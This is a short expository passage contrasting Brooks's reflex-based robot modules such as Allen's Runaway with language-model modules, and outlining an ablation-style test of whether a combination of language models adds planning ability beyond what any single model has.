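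Language-model modules differ from Brooks's reflexes because each may already contain models of the world. Allen's Runaway module compared a force with a threshold, and a person can read its whole program and confirm that it can't predict anything. A language model has billions of learned parameters, and a single call can produce a plan with many steps. Given the five landmarks and the distances between them, a capable model could find the shortest route from A to E alone. If a collection of such models plans, that ability may come from one of the models rather than from their combination.

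To test whether combining the modules adds planning, researchers would need tasks that every module fails alone, even when it has all the information available to the others. If the combined system succeeded, they could then cut the connections between modules one at a time, as they could cut Toto's links.
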